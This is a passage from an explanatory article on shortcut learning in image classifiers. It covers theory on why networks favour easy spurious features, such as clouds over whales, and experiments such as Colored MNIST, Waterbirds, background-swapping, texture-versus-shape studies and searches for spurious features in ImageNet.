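Size counts twice because a larger feature's weight grows faster and each unit of that weight adds more to the output. Suppose the clouds have size 3 and are right 80% of the time, while the whale cue has size 1 and is right 90% of the time. The clouds' contribution to the output then grows at a rate of 9 × 0.6 = 5.4, and the whale cue's at 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. After the first steps the clouds contribute almost seven times as much as the whale cue, and the model labels every whale under a clear sky "no whale". With equal sizes the rates would be 0.6 and 0.8, and the whale cue would lead from the start. The clouds lead once they are more than about 1.16 times as large as the whale cue.

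In a photograph, a feature's size can be the area it covers. If nine pixels carry the same signal, nine weights grow at once, which has the same effect as one feature of size 3.

### What longer training changes

In this example, the clouds have more influence than the whale cue only early in training. The whale cue is sometimes wrong, so no combination of the two features classifies every photograph correctly, and the log-loss has a single minimum. If the cues are independent within each class, the clouds contribute ln 4 = 1.39 at that minimum and the whale cue contributes ln 9 = 2.20, the same values as in the log-odds calculation. The size of each feature doesn't affect these contributions, because training can make up for a small feature with a large weight.

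It takes time to get there, however. With a step size of 0.01, the clouds' contribution passes 1 after about 90 steps, and the whale cue's contribution does not catch up until about step 660. Stopping at step 500 would produce a classifier that relies on the clouds and is right 80% of the time, although 90% was possible.

Hermann and colleagues likewise found that linear models, which only add up weighted inputs, were relatively unbiased on data of this overlapping kind. The bias appeared when they added one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. They also proved a version of this result for very wide networks with one hidden layer, using an approximation to the ReLU and assuming that each class forms a tight cluster. In their formula, the network is biased towards the more available feature if that feature's size times its separation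 between the classes exceeds the same product for the other feature. If the clouds are right 80% of the time and the whale cue 90%, their separations are 0.84 and 1.28, so the network would be biased towards the clouds if they were more than about 1.5 times as large as the whale cue.

Training data are separable when some combination of features classifies every photograph correctly. The log-loss then has no minimum, because larger weights always reduce it further, and only the ratio between the weights settles. For linear classifiers, it settles at the ratio given by the maximum-margin solution. The margin of a photograph is yf, which is large when the answer is correct and confident. The maximum-margin solution is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that gives every training photograph a margin of at least 1.

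If the cloud feature has size 3, the whale feature has size 1, and both match the label every time, this solution gives them weights of 0.3 and 0.1. The clouds then contribute 0.9 to the output and the whale contributes 0.1. A whale under a clear sky gets an output of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and further training does not correct this.

The result changes if the shortcut is wrong for a few training examples. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied such a shortcut alongside a core feature that always predicts the label. If the data contain only these two features, the maximum-margin solution ignores the shortcut, because any weight on it would reduce the margin of the examples where it is wrong. But gradient descent approaches this solution extremely slowly. The shortcut's share of the output shrinks only in proportion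 to 1/ln t, where t is the training time.

The whale example shows how slow this is. Suppose the clouds match the label 95% of the time, the whale cue always matches it, and the two cues are equal in size. Under the exponential loss, which is closely related to the log-loss but easier to analyse, the clouds' contribution levels off at half of ln 19, or 1.47, while the whale's keeps growing like ln t, where t is training time (steps times step size). The clouds still contribute about 24% as much as the whale at t = 1,000 and about 11% at t = 1,000,000. At t = 1,000, the classifier would still misclassify a distant whale with a fifth of the usual signal under a clear sky.

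### Simplicity bias

So far both features have been related to the label in a simple way, with more of the feature always meaning "whale". Recognising a whale in a photograph takes a more complicated rule, because the animal can appear at any distance and angle. Standard training tends to find simple rules first, or to find only simple rules, and this tendency is called simplicity bias.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) defined a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate the classes. A linear feature needs one piece, while a "slab" feature, in which the two classes alternate in bands, needs several. Their theorem concerns a network with one hidden ReLU layer, trained on a linear feature, a three-band feature and many inputs of pure noise. Either the linear or the banded feature is enough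 to classify every example. After a few training steps the network has almost no test error, but its weights on the linear feature are larger than those on the banded feature by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of inputs. The proof assumes artificial data, the hinge loss and a fixed output layer.

The experiments show more than the theorem proves. In one, the simple feature could predict only 95% of the labels, while each complex feature, with seven bands, could predict all of them. The networks still relied on the simple feature alone and, like the cloud rule, scored about 95% on new data. When Shah and colleagues removed that feature, the same networks learned the complex ones and reached 100%, like the faultless whale detector.

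The researchers also placed a picture of a handwritten 0 above each picture of a car and a 1 above each truck. Four standard image networks scored 100% by using the digits. Swapping the vehicles at random made no difference to the networks' answers, although one of these networks could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when there were no digits.

The bands and joined pictures make the contrast between easy and hard features unusually sharp. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out that earlier work relied on such semi-synthetic data because researchers had no general, rigorous definition of a feature. The paper supplies one, but only for networks with one hidden layer. The result may also depend on the training algorithm. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares plain gradient descent with Adam, a popular variant that adapts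 the step size for each weight. On artificial clusters, gradient descent produced a straight boundary, while Adam produced a curved one closer to the best possible classifier. But Shah and colleagues had seen extreme simplicity bias with several optimisers, so changing the optimiser does not reliably remove it.

### Gradient starvation

Learning one feature early can also slow a network's learning of others. Each photograph changes the weights in proportion to its error, which is one minus the probability the network gives the correct label. This error starts at 0.5. Once the clouds alone give a whale photograph an output of 3, the error is 0.05, and the photograph changes the whale cue's weight only a tenth as much as it did at the start, even though the whale is still there to learn from.

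In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) define one feature as starving another if making the first stronger reduces the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens when two features differ in strength and are weakly coupled, meaning that they occur partly in the same examples. The proof assumes two classes, log-loss with a penalty on large weights, and a network so wide that its internal features barely change during training.

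Their demonstration used points arranged in two interlocking crescents. When the crescents overlapped slightly, a network learned a curved boundary that used both directions. When a small shift left a narrow gap between them that a straight line could pass through, the network learned the line and used only one direction. Longer training, the Adam optimizer and several standard methods against overfitting did not restore the curved boundary. Pezeshki and colleagues add that starvation can be useful if the strong feature also holds in the new data, because suppressing weaker features may then prevent overfitting.

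The exceptions counteract starvation. When the network misclassifies a clear-sky whale because it relies on clouds, that photograph's factor stays close to 1, so it keeps increasing the whale cue's weight. The outcome depends on whether there are enough such photographs. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies this in a network that learns its internal features, with one hidden ReLU layer and ordinary training on small random batches. The label depends on whether two inputs agree, so neither input predicts it alone. A third input, the shortcut, usually equals the label.

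They prove that the network learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast. If exceptions are vanishingly rare, it classifies almost all ordinary examples correctly and almost all exceptions wrongly, even with enough data to learn the real rule if there were no shortcut. The theorem does not cover the case where exceptions make up a fixed share of the data. In simulations where that share was large enough, the network learned the real rule later, at around step 500, but kept the shortcut in a separate set of units.

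LaBonte and Muthukumar also analyse an idealised single unit in which the core feature starts out tiny. If a share λ of the examples are exceptions, the core feature grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ).

| Share of exceptions | Growth rate of the core feature |
|---|---|
| 5%, as in the whale collection | 0.28 |
| 1% | 0.091 |
| 0.1% | 0.014 |

With one exception in a thousand, the core feature would take about twenty times as long to emerge as with one in twenty.

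Other recent work found the same order of learning. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that, early in training, very wide networks learn a common and strong spurious feature faster than the core feature. Li and colleagues observed that, with coloured handwritten digits, colour came first and the shape of the digit became dominant only later.

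### Memorising the exceptions

A large network can also get the 50 exceptions right by memorising them, while using the clouds for the rest. The exceptions then produce almost no error either, so training no longer pushes the network to learn to recognise the whale.

In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) explain the preference for shortcuts as a tendency to memorise as few examples as possible. A network that follows clouds with 95% reliability has to memorise 50 of the 1,000 whale photographs, while one that follows a whale cue with 90% reliability has to memorise 100. If the whale cue were 97% reliable, the network would have to memorise only 30, fewer than with clouds.

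The proof uses a linear model with a noisy core feature, a cleaner shortcut feature and many noise inputs that let the model memorise individual examples. The maximum-margin solution has the smallest weights that fit every training example, and each memorised example adds to those weights. With enough noise inputs, the model misclassifies at least two thirds of its worst group when exceptions make up less than about one example in 2,000 and the shortcut is much less noisy than the core feature. Without the noise inputs, and with extra weight on the exceptions, the worst-group error is below a quarter.

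Sagawa and colleagues saw the same pattern in photographs. They trained networks of different sizes to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which few of the blond people are men, and gave extra weight to small groups such as blond men. Average accuracy improved with size, but worst-group accuracy was 74% for the smallest network and below 40% for large ones that fitted every training photograph. The extra weight did not protect the large networks, and in the linear theory it cannot, because the maximum-margin solution requires a margin of at least 1 on every example, regardless of its weight in training.

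The number of memorised examples does not explain why training could favour the clouds over a perfect whale detector, which leaves nothing to memorise. Puli and colleagues explain this by the size of the weights. Suppose the whale cue is perfect and has size 1. Using it alone to reach a margin of 1 takes a weight of 1, so the sum of squared weights is 1. Now suppose the clouds have size 10 and each photograph also contains 10,000 random details of size about 1. A cloud weight of 0.1 gives the ordinary photographs a margin of 1 and adds only 0.01 to the sum of squares. The 50 exceptions then have a margin of −1, and each needs an extra 2 from its random details. Spread over 10,000 details, this adds 4/10,000 per exception, or 0.02 in all. Using the clouds and memorising the exceptions therefore gives a sum of about 0.03, against 1 for the whale cue. The memorised details slightly disturb the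 margins of the other photographs, but the weights can be adjusted to correct for this while keeping the sum well below 1.

Puli and colleagues prove that the maximum-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the perfect core feature when exceptions to the shortcut make up less than a tenth of the examples, there are enough random details relative to the exceptions, and the shortcut is large enough. This can happen even when the model has fewer weights than examples. In their simulation, a linear model with 300 inputs learned from 1,000 examples, with a shortcut of size 10 that was right 90% of the time. The model fitted every training example, but on new data it was right about 90% of the time where the shortcut held and only about 30% where it did not, even though one input, the core feature, always gave the answer.

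They say the cause is the unequal margins that this solution allows. If a linear classifier had fewer inputs than examples and gave every example the same margin, it would have to ignore the shortcut completely.

Nagarajan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without relying on size. They observed that a linear classifier needs larger weights to fit more pictures, probably because a larger collection includes harder ones. The 50 exceptions contain fewer faint or half-submerged whales than the full 1,000 photographs. A classifier could therefore handle the exceptions with a modest whale detector and use the clouds as an additional cue for the rest. Its total weights would be smaller than those of a detector that had to recognise every whale by itself. In this account, the classifier learns something about whales rather than memorising the exceptions, but it still relies on the sky when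 a whale is difficult to recognise.

*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports that a small set of neurons is critical for memorisation in deep networks. These neurons resemble the separate sets of units in LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations, although those units had learned the real rule instead of single examples.

### From small models to real networks

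In all these theories, an easy feature has an early advantage, but they differ on whether it lasts. That depends on how reliable the core feature is, how many exceptions there are, how easily the model can memorise them and when training stops. Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that no single mechanism explains every failure, even in the simplest tasks.

The proofs make assumptions that working image classifiers don't fully meet. The maximum-margin results describe what happens as training continues forever, and the clearest of them apply to linear models. The theorems on availability and starvation assume very wide networks whose internal features hardly change during training, whereas real image networks learn their features in many layers. Engineers also often start from a network already trained on other pictures, so its weights are far from zero and it may already contain a good animal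 detector. That could reduce the clouds' early advantage in training, but Hermann and colleagues found that the background affected bird classifiers of this kind.

The size of a feature is also hard to measure outside artificial data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) estimated availability from trained models and found that it rose when the shortcut matched the label more often, so the estimate depends on predictivity. The measure also missed a second shortcut that the model learned later. Nobody can yet calculate the feature size of the clouds in a collection of whale photographs. The theory helps explain why a network follows the clouds, but it does not let researchers predict whether a particular network will.

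### When the photographs cannot settle what the label means

All these accounts assume that the training data contain some reason to prefer the whale. The data contain no such reason if every whale photograph is cloudy and every other photograph is clear. A whale detector and a cloud detector would then give the same answers on all 1,000 photographs, so they would have the same error. The network would learn whichever is easier to learn, which may well be the cloud detector.

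The 50 exceptions in the original collection rule out "cloudy" as the meaning of the label only if the labels are correct. Only the whale fits every label, but someone who believed that the label meant "cloudy" could treat the exceptions as a 5% rate of labelling mistakes.

The ambiguity is harder to remove when the cues are imperfect. *ZIN* (2022) proves that if photographs come from several sources but nobody records which came from where, the core and spurious features can swap roles without changing the data. Suppose two boats supply equal numbers of photographs. In one version, the whale cue is right 90% of the time on both boats, while clouds match the label 95% of the time on one and 65% on the other. In another version, clouds match the label 80% of the time on both boats, while the whale cue is right 95% of the time on one and 85% on the other. When the photographs are combined,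 the whale cue is right 90% of the time and clouds match the label 80% of the time in both versions. If the cues are independent on each boat, every combination of whale cue, sky and label is also equally common in both versions, so no algorithm can determine which version is true from the photographs and labels alone.

A record of which boat took each photograph would reveal which cue was stable. A person marking the whale in a few pictures could do the same, and many methods for removing shortcuts add information of this kind. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) shows, however, that recovery becomes statistically impossible when sources such as the boats are too similar. Its criterion for success also requires differences between sources to expose every spurious component. If both boats had photographed whales with one camera and empty water with another, comparing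 the boats would not reveal that the classifier was recognising the camera.

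## Experiments that plant or remove a shortcut

Photographs and labels alone may not be enough to determine whether a classifier should have used the whale or the clouds. Experimenters can avoid this problem by making their own pictures. They choose the shortcut, decide how often it matches the label, and test the trained classifier on pictures where the two no longer match.

### Coloured digits

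*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), which proposed a training method for avoiding shortcuts, introduced a test called Colored MNIST. MNIST is a collection of small grey pictures of handwritten digits. The task is to tell digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9. The researchers gave a random quarter of the pictures the wrong label, then coloured each digit red or green. The colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training set and 90% in another, but only 10% in the test set.

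On average, colour predicts the label correctly for 85% of the training pictures, and the shape of the digit does so for 75%. The corresponding log-odds weights are 1.73 for colour and 1.10 for shape, so the best predictor for the training pictures follows colour whenever the two disagree. After standard training, a small network scored 87.4% on those pictures but 17.1% on the test set, where random guessing would score 50%. The same kind of network, given only grey digits, scored 73.0% on the test set, close to the 75% limit set by the wrong labels. Colour therefore lowered test accuracy by about 56 percentage points.

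A classifier that used only colour would score 85% in training and 10% on the test. The network did slightly better on both, probably because it had memorised some of the exceptions and so did not follow the colour in every new picture.

Later papers differ on the number of pictures. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) gives 30,000 in each training set and 10,000 in the test set, while *Fishr* (2021) implies 25,000 in each training set.

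The wrong labels make colour the better predictor, which nearly guarantees the failure, so the experiment can't show whether networks also prefer colour because it is easier to detect. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) included a version with the roles swapped, in which colour had the stable link to the label and the digit did not. The percentages were the same, yet one failure of the method from *Invariant Risk Minimization* was clearest in the swapped version, so the way a network processes each feature also matters. Colored MNIST is also a harsh test because it reverses the link between colour and label, whereas a new coast would usually only weaken the link between clouds and whales. If colour had been unrelated to the label in the test set, the colour rule would have scored 50%.

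### Birds on land and water

The Waterbirds dataset is much closer to the whale example. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) cut birds out of photographs from a research collection that includes every bird's exact outline, and pasted them onto other scenes. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, puffins and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The water backgrounds show oceans or natural lakes, and the land backgrounds bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind are on the matching background, the same share as in the whale collection.

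The training set has 4,795 photographs, and only 56 of them show a waterbird on land. Those 56 are 5% of the waterbirds, so there must be about 1,100 waterbirds and 3,700 landbirds, with about 180 of the landbirds on water. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) lists another 1,199 photographs for choosing the training settings and 5,794 for testing.

In the test set, half of each kind of bird are on land and half on water. If the proportions were the same as in training, the test set would have fewer than 70 waterbirds on land, and an accuracy of 60% on them would be uncertain by about six percentage points. The even split provides about ten times as many, which reduces the uncertainty to about two points. Sagawa and colleagues point out that they could split the birds evenly only because they made the pictures themselves. When they report average accuracy, they weight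 each group by its share of the training set.

They took ResNet-50, a larger version of ResNet-18, already trained on other photographs, and trained it further on Waterbirds in several ways. Every row below except the first shows a result of standard training. The last row comes from *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023).

| Classifier | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy on the training photographs |
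|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that uses only the background | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| One pass through the training set | 93.8% | 6.7% | 7.1% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% | 35.7% |
| Usual settings, 300 passes | 97.3% | 60.0% | 100% |
| Later rerun | 98.1% | 70.7% | not given |

After one pass through the training data, the network did little better than the background rule on its worst group, as predicted by the theory that the shortcut has an early advantage. After 300 passes, it classified every training photograph correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but still misclassified 40% of its worst group in the test. It had learned something about birds and memorised the remaining exceptions. With the strong penalty, which made memorising harder, the network misclassified most of the worst group even in training.

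Worst-group accuracy ranges from about 7% to 71% under standard training, while average accuracy stays between 94% and 98%. The gap a paper reports between the two therefore depends partly on its training settings.

Class imbalance, as well as the background, makes a classifier less likely to recognize a waterbird on land. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one in the training set, so a classifier in doubt is more often right if it answers "landbird". The imbalance shifts the log-odds against a waterbird by 1.19, and a land background shifts them by 2.94. A few labels may also be wrong, since *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) also uses a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels.

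### Separating objects from their backgrounds

Waterbirds shows how a network uses a link between bird and background that the experimenters set at 95%. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, studied links that photographers had created unintentionally. They sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish), each with 5,045 training photographs and 450 test photographs, and then separated the objects from their backgrounds.

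In one set of experiments, researchers removed the object from each photograph and trained networks on what was left. These networks classified about 40 to 50% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 11% for random guessing. Accuracy was similar whether or not the test photographs included their objects. Backgrounds in ordinary photographs therefore carry a lot of information about the label, but part of this score may come from the object, because the researchers removed a rectangle around it and the rectangle's size is a clue to the class. A network trained only on objects against black backgrounds still scored about 23% on pictures without objects.

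A network that scores well on backgrounds alone may still ignore them when the object is visible. To test this, Xiao and colleagues cut out the objects and pasted each one onto the background of another photograph. In one version, the new background came from the same class, so a dog might move from one garden to another. In another, it came from a random class, so the dog might end up under water. Both versions have flaws from pasting, such as rough edges, but only the random one breaks the link between background and label.

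| ResNet-50 trained on | Original photographs | Background from the same class | Background from a random class |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nine classes | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% |
| All of ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% |

For the network trained on the nine classes, pasting lowered accuracy by 6.4 points, and losing a helpful background lowered it by another 14.3. For the network trained on all of ImageNet, the drops were 13.9 points from pasting and only 6.0 from losing the background. Because the total drops were similar, comparing only the original photographs with the random backgrounds would suggest that both networks depended on the background to about the same extent. Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain why the second network depended on it less. Training on finer classes reduced the effect of the background by only 2.3 points.

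The researchers also made a similar training set sixteen times as large by adding more photographs of the same kind. Accuracy rose on every test, but the effect of the background again hardly changed, which is consistent with the whale boat calculation.

For 87.5% of the objects, the researchers found at least one background that made the network answer with the background's class. But they searched for the most misleading background for each object, and a typical background misleads the network much less often. They also estimate that a network needed the background to classify about 35% of the photographs correctly. It classified these photographs correctly when they were whole and wrongly when the object was pasted onto a random background, so the pasting itself may have caused some of the errors.

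Xiao and colleagues also removed the shortcut by training a network on objects with random backgrounds. On such pictures, it was 17.3 percentage points more accurate than a network trained on the originals, and on backgrounds without objects it scored only 15%, barely above chance. But it did worse than the other network on the original photographs, where backgrounds are informative. People use context too, especially when an object is blurred, and the experiment cannot determine how much a network should use the background.

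### Whether pasting exaggerates the problem

A common objection to these experiments is that cutting and pasting can make a classifier fail for reasons unrelated to the shortcut, and the figures for the network trained on all of ImageNet support it. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) uses another kind of control. It places the cut-out objects on plain black, plain white or random noise to measure how well a network recognises an object without a scene around it. These pictures are also unlike anything in an ordinary training set, so a network could fail on them because they are unfamiliar rather than because it relies on the scene.

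The objection is weaker for Waterbirds because every image in all four groups, in both training and test sets, is a bird pasted onto a background. Rough edges could lower accuracy in general but would not explain why classifiers do worse on waterbirds over land than over water. The unusually simple backgrounds are a better reason for doubt. Waterbirds uses only forest and open water, whereas a real collection would include beaches, marshes, harbours and birds in flight against the sky. The experimenters also chose to match bird and background in 95% of the training images. The size of the accuracy gap is therefore no guide to the gap in ordinary collections, where the link may be weaker and the backgrounds harder to tell apart.

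Four groups may also be too few for a real collection, which can have several shortcuts, including some nobody has thought of. For this reason, a later benchmark called UrbanCars plants two shortcuts at once. Photographs within a group also differ. When *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* changed the mix of species within the rare groups of Waterbirds, most of the correction methods it compared lost a good deal of worst-group accuracy. A method that does well on the 56 waterbirds on land and others like them may therefore do worse on different waterbirds on land.

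The best defence of these experiments is that only a planted shortcut has a known right answer. In Colored MNIST, the researchers could train the same network without the colour and measure exactly how much the colour had lowered its accuracy. In Waterbirds, they know that moving a gull from a lake to a forest leaves the correct label unchanged, because they defined the label by species. An ordinary photograph of a gull in a forest might also differ from one of a gull on a lake in lighting, distance and posture, any of which could cause the error. Planted shortcuts are therefore good evidence about causes and a good way to check whether a method can find a known shortcut, but they offer almost no evidence about how common shortcuts are.

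### Texture against shape

Experiments on texture and shape have no such agreed answer, and researchers have argued about them for years. Many had assumed that image networks combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They studied convolutional networks (CNNs), then the standard type of image network, which build up their answer from small patches of the picture. They used style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 pictures in which shape and texture conflicted, including one of a cat with the skin of an elephant.

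People and four networks sorted these pictures into 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people went by shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50 22.1%. The other three networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%. Many of the pictures were hard for both people and networks.

The researchers then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, and trained a new ResNet-50 on the result. It went by shape 81% of the time. Since the network's design was the same, the preference for texture must have come largely from the training pictures. Texture does help with ordinary ImageNet photographs. A network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the correct label among its top five answers for 70.0% of them, but only 10.0% of the repainted ones.

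*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) soon qualified the result. Architectures that did better on ImageNet generally had less texture bias, and the paper distinguished how much information about shape a network contains from how much that information affects its answers. The whale classifier that has a usable whale cue but always classifies by the sky is an extreme case of this difference.

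### Removing a cue instead of contradicting it

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, criticise the pictures with conflicting cues for three reasons. The borrowed texture included colour and pieces of outline. It also filled the background, so the pictures contained more texture than shape. The people in the experiment answered by clicking icons that showed the outlines of the 16 categories, which may have nudged them towards shape.

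Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time instead and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 800 photographs from 16 categories and tested 20 people and a dozen networks. To weaken texture, they smoothed the surfaces while keeping the main edges. To disrupt shape, they cut each photograph into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3 by 3 grid breaks up the overall outline, and a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up parts such as heads and wheels. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the unaltered photographs.

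| | Texture smoothed | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% |
| CLIP, trained on pictures with captions | 95% | 96% | 76% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape, meaning the contours of an object's parts, and that better training reduces this dependence. But their comparison between texture and shape is not quite even. In their measurements on ImageNet photographs, smoothing of this kind left about 52% of the texture, while the finer shuffle left about 18% of the shape. ResNet-50 might have lost more accuracy if the smoothing had removed as much texture as the shuffle removed shape. They acknowledge that their alterations only weaken each cue and may add artefacts.

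The two kinds of experiment also measure different things, so both results can be right. Removing a cue tests whether a classifier can be accurate without it, while putting two cues in conflict tests which cue it follows. In the first example, the clouds were right 95% of the time and the whale cue 90%. If someone cropped the sky out of the photographs, the classifier would have to use the whale cue, and its accuracy would fall only from 95% to 90%. That looks like a slight dependence on clouds, but the same classifier follows the sky whenever the two cues disagree.

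Burgert and colleagues also found that networks for medical images depended more on colour, while networks for aerial and satellite images depended more on texture. Fields and housing estates look like textures from above, so texture may be a core feature in those images.

### Silhouettes filled with crosses

Silhouette studies test whether networks can recognize an object when only its outline helps. In an early one, *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, researchers filled 40 outlines with the texture of a different object, and the network VGG-19 named the shape as its first answer for only five. In *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, Baker and Elder (2022) rearranged animal silhouettes to disrupt the overall arrangement while keeping the local features. They concluded that networks miss this arrangement, which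 people notice.

A larger study appeared in the journal iScience in September 2026. According to dpa-AFX's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University compared people with more than 200 networks of many designs. They altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. They turned some into plain black silhouettes and others into patches of texture, such as fur, without an outline. In a third kind, many small copies of an object filled the frame, which kept the details but destroyed the overall shape.

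No network matched the human pattern of successes and failures across all these conditions, and the networks did worse than people whenever only the silhouette was available. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People still named them easily, but most of the networks failed, labelling cats and butterflies as crossword puzzles, window grilles or chain mail. Deutschlandfunk's *Studie* (2026) reports the same results. Neither news report gives accuracy figures, so they show that the networks did worse than people but not by how much.

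*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, published in PLOS ONE in May 2026, gives figures for a similar comparison. When pictures combined only the outline of one object with the texture of another, the labels from five of the best networks matched the shape in 35% of trials and the texture in 27%. People named the shape in 87% of trials, but the researchers had told them which cue to report, whereas the networks only labelled the picture. The instructions alone cannot explain the gap, because the networks' labels matched one of the two objects in only 61% of trials, still below 87%. Their labels also matched the shape slightly more often than the texture, unlike those of ResNet-50 in 2018.

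The 2025 and 2026 results are compatible if networks depend on the contours of parts, because smoothing a photograph keeps those contours while a black silhouette removes all the ones inside the outline. The evidence on systems trained on pictures with text is less consistent. In the shuffling experiment, CLIP kept as much of its accuracy as people did. But dpa-AFX reports that such systems, though generally closer to people, lost that advantage when the overall shape was disrupted or was the only cue.

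The picture does contain a grid of crosses, so whether "crossword puzzle" is an error depends on what the label was meant to describe. ImageNet's labels name the objects in ordinary photographs, where an object's outline and surface texture almost always indicate the same class. The labels do not specify which should count when the two conflict.

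## What is found in existing photo collections and models in use

To find out how often shortcuts arise when nobody plants them, researchers have examined photo collections and models built for ordinary purposes. Two teams have searched for shortcuts in all 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a collection used to train many networks.

### How neural PCA found the bird feeder

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, looked for features that alone can produce an object's label when the object is missing. They call such features harmful, to distinguish them from ordinary context. One of their main examples is the hummingbird feeder.

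Their method, neural PCA, starts at ResNet-50's second-to-last layer, where the network has reduced a photograph to 2,048 numbers, one from each neuron. The network calculates a score for "hummingbird" by multiplying each number by a weight, then adding up the results and a constant, so each neuron makes a known contribution to the score.

Neuhaus and colleagues recorded these 2,048 contributions for every training photograph of a hummingbird and subtracted the average. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical method for finding which numbers in a table rise and fall together. If some of the photographs show a feeder, the neurons that respond to feeders contribute more in those photographs than in the rest, so they tend to end up in the same component. The contributions of the components add up exactly, so the score for any photograph is

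score = constant + α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + …,

where each α is the number of points that one component adds. For example, if a feeder raises the contributions of two neurons by 2 points each and changes nothing else, the feeder component has an α of 4.

A person has to look at pictures to work out what each component stands for, because the mathematics does not show this. For each component, the researchers collected the five training photographs with the highest α, along with heatmaps. They also altered a plain grey picture, within a fixed limit, to make α as large as possible. For the second component of "hummingbird", the resulting picture showed a feeder and no bird. Generating pictures this way requires a network that has gone through adversarial training, in which it learns from pictures altered to mislead it until small alterations no longer change its answers. With an ordinary network, the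 procedure would produce noise.

For each category, one researcher looked at the ten components whose generated pictures the network labelled most confidently. The researcher marked a component as spurious if the generated picture mainly showed something other than the object, the five photographs all contained that thing, and the heatmaps were mostly off the object. This took about 45 seconds per category, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. A second person checked the 337 marked components and removed the doubtful ones, which left 322 features in 233 categories. This check could not add features that the researcher had missed.

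### Feeders without hummingbirds

To test its findings, the team then searched OpenImages, a separate collection of 9 million photographs, and in some cases the photo site Flickr, for pictures that contained the feature but not the object. Four networks labelled empty feeders "hummingbird". They gave the same label to bees on a feeder, although "bee" is also an ImageNet category. They labelled graffiti "freight car" and eucalyptus plants "koala". They also labelled many fountains "fireboat", because jets of water are more common in the training photographs of fireboats.

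Only 15% of the training photographs of hummingbirds show a feeder, and another 15% show part of one. Like the watermarks on apples, feeders can still be strong evidence. If they appeared in 0.01% of the photographs in other categories, seeing one would multiply the odds of a hummingbird by 0.15/0.0001 = 1,500, enough to overcome the initial odds of 999 to 1 against any single category. The real evidence is stronger, since Neuhaus and colleagues report that hummingbird feeders appear in no other category. Because feeders appear only with hummingbirds, ImageNet's own test photographs are unlikely to expose the problem.

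To compare classifiers, the team built a test collection called Spurious ImageNet, with 75 photographs for each of 100 features. Classifiers are scored on each feature by the area under the curve (AUC). For the feeder, this is the probability that a classifier assigns a higher probability to "hummingbird" for a random test photograph of a hummingbird than for a random photograph of a feeder alone. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that cannot tell the two kinds of photograph apart scores 0.5. The network used for the search averaged 0.63 over the 100 features, and three stronger networks trained only on ImageNet averaged between 0.80 and 0.88.

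The researchers kept a photograph only if at least two of their four networks had already mislabelled it, so these scores do not measure how often a feeder misleads a classifier in ordinary use.

### Otters on land

Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, counted spurious features more broadly, including those that were not enough to produce the label by themselves. They also used an adversarially trained network, but examined single neurons instead of combinations. For each category they took the five neurons that contributed most to the score on average, and people judged whether each one responded to the object or to something else. Of these 5,000 links between a neuron and a category, 630 (12.6%) were judged spurious, spread over 357 categories. The same neuron can be a core feature for one category and a spurious one for another, as a neuron that responds to flowers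 is for "daisy" and "monarch butterfly".

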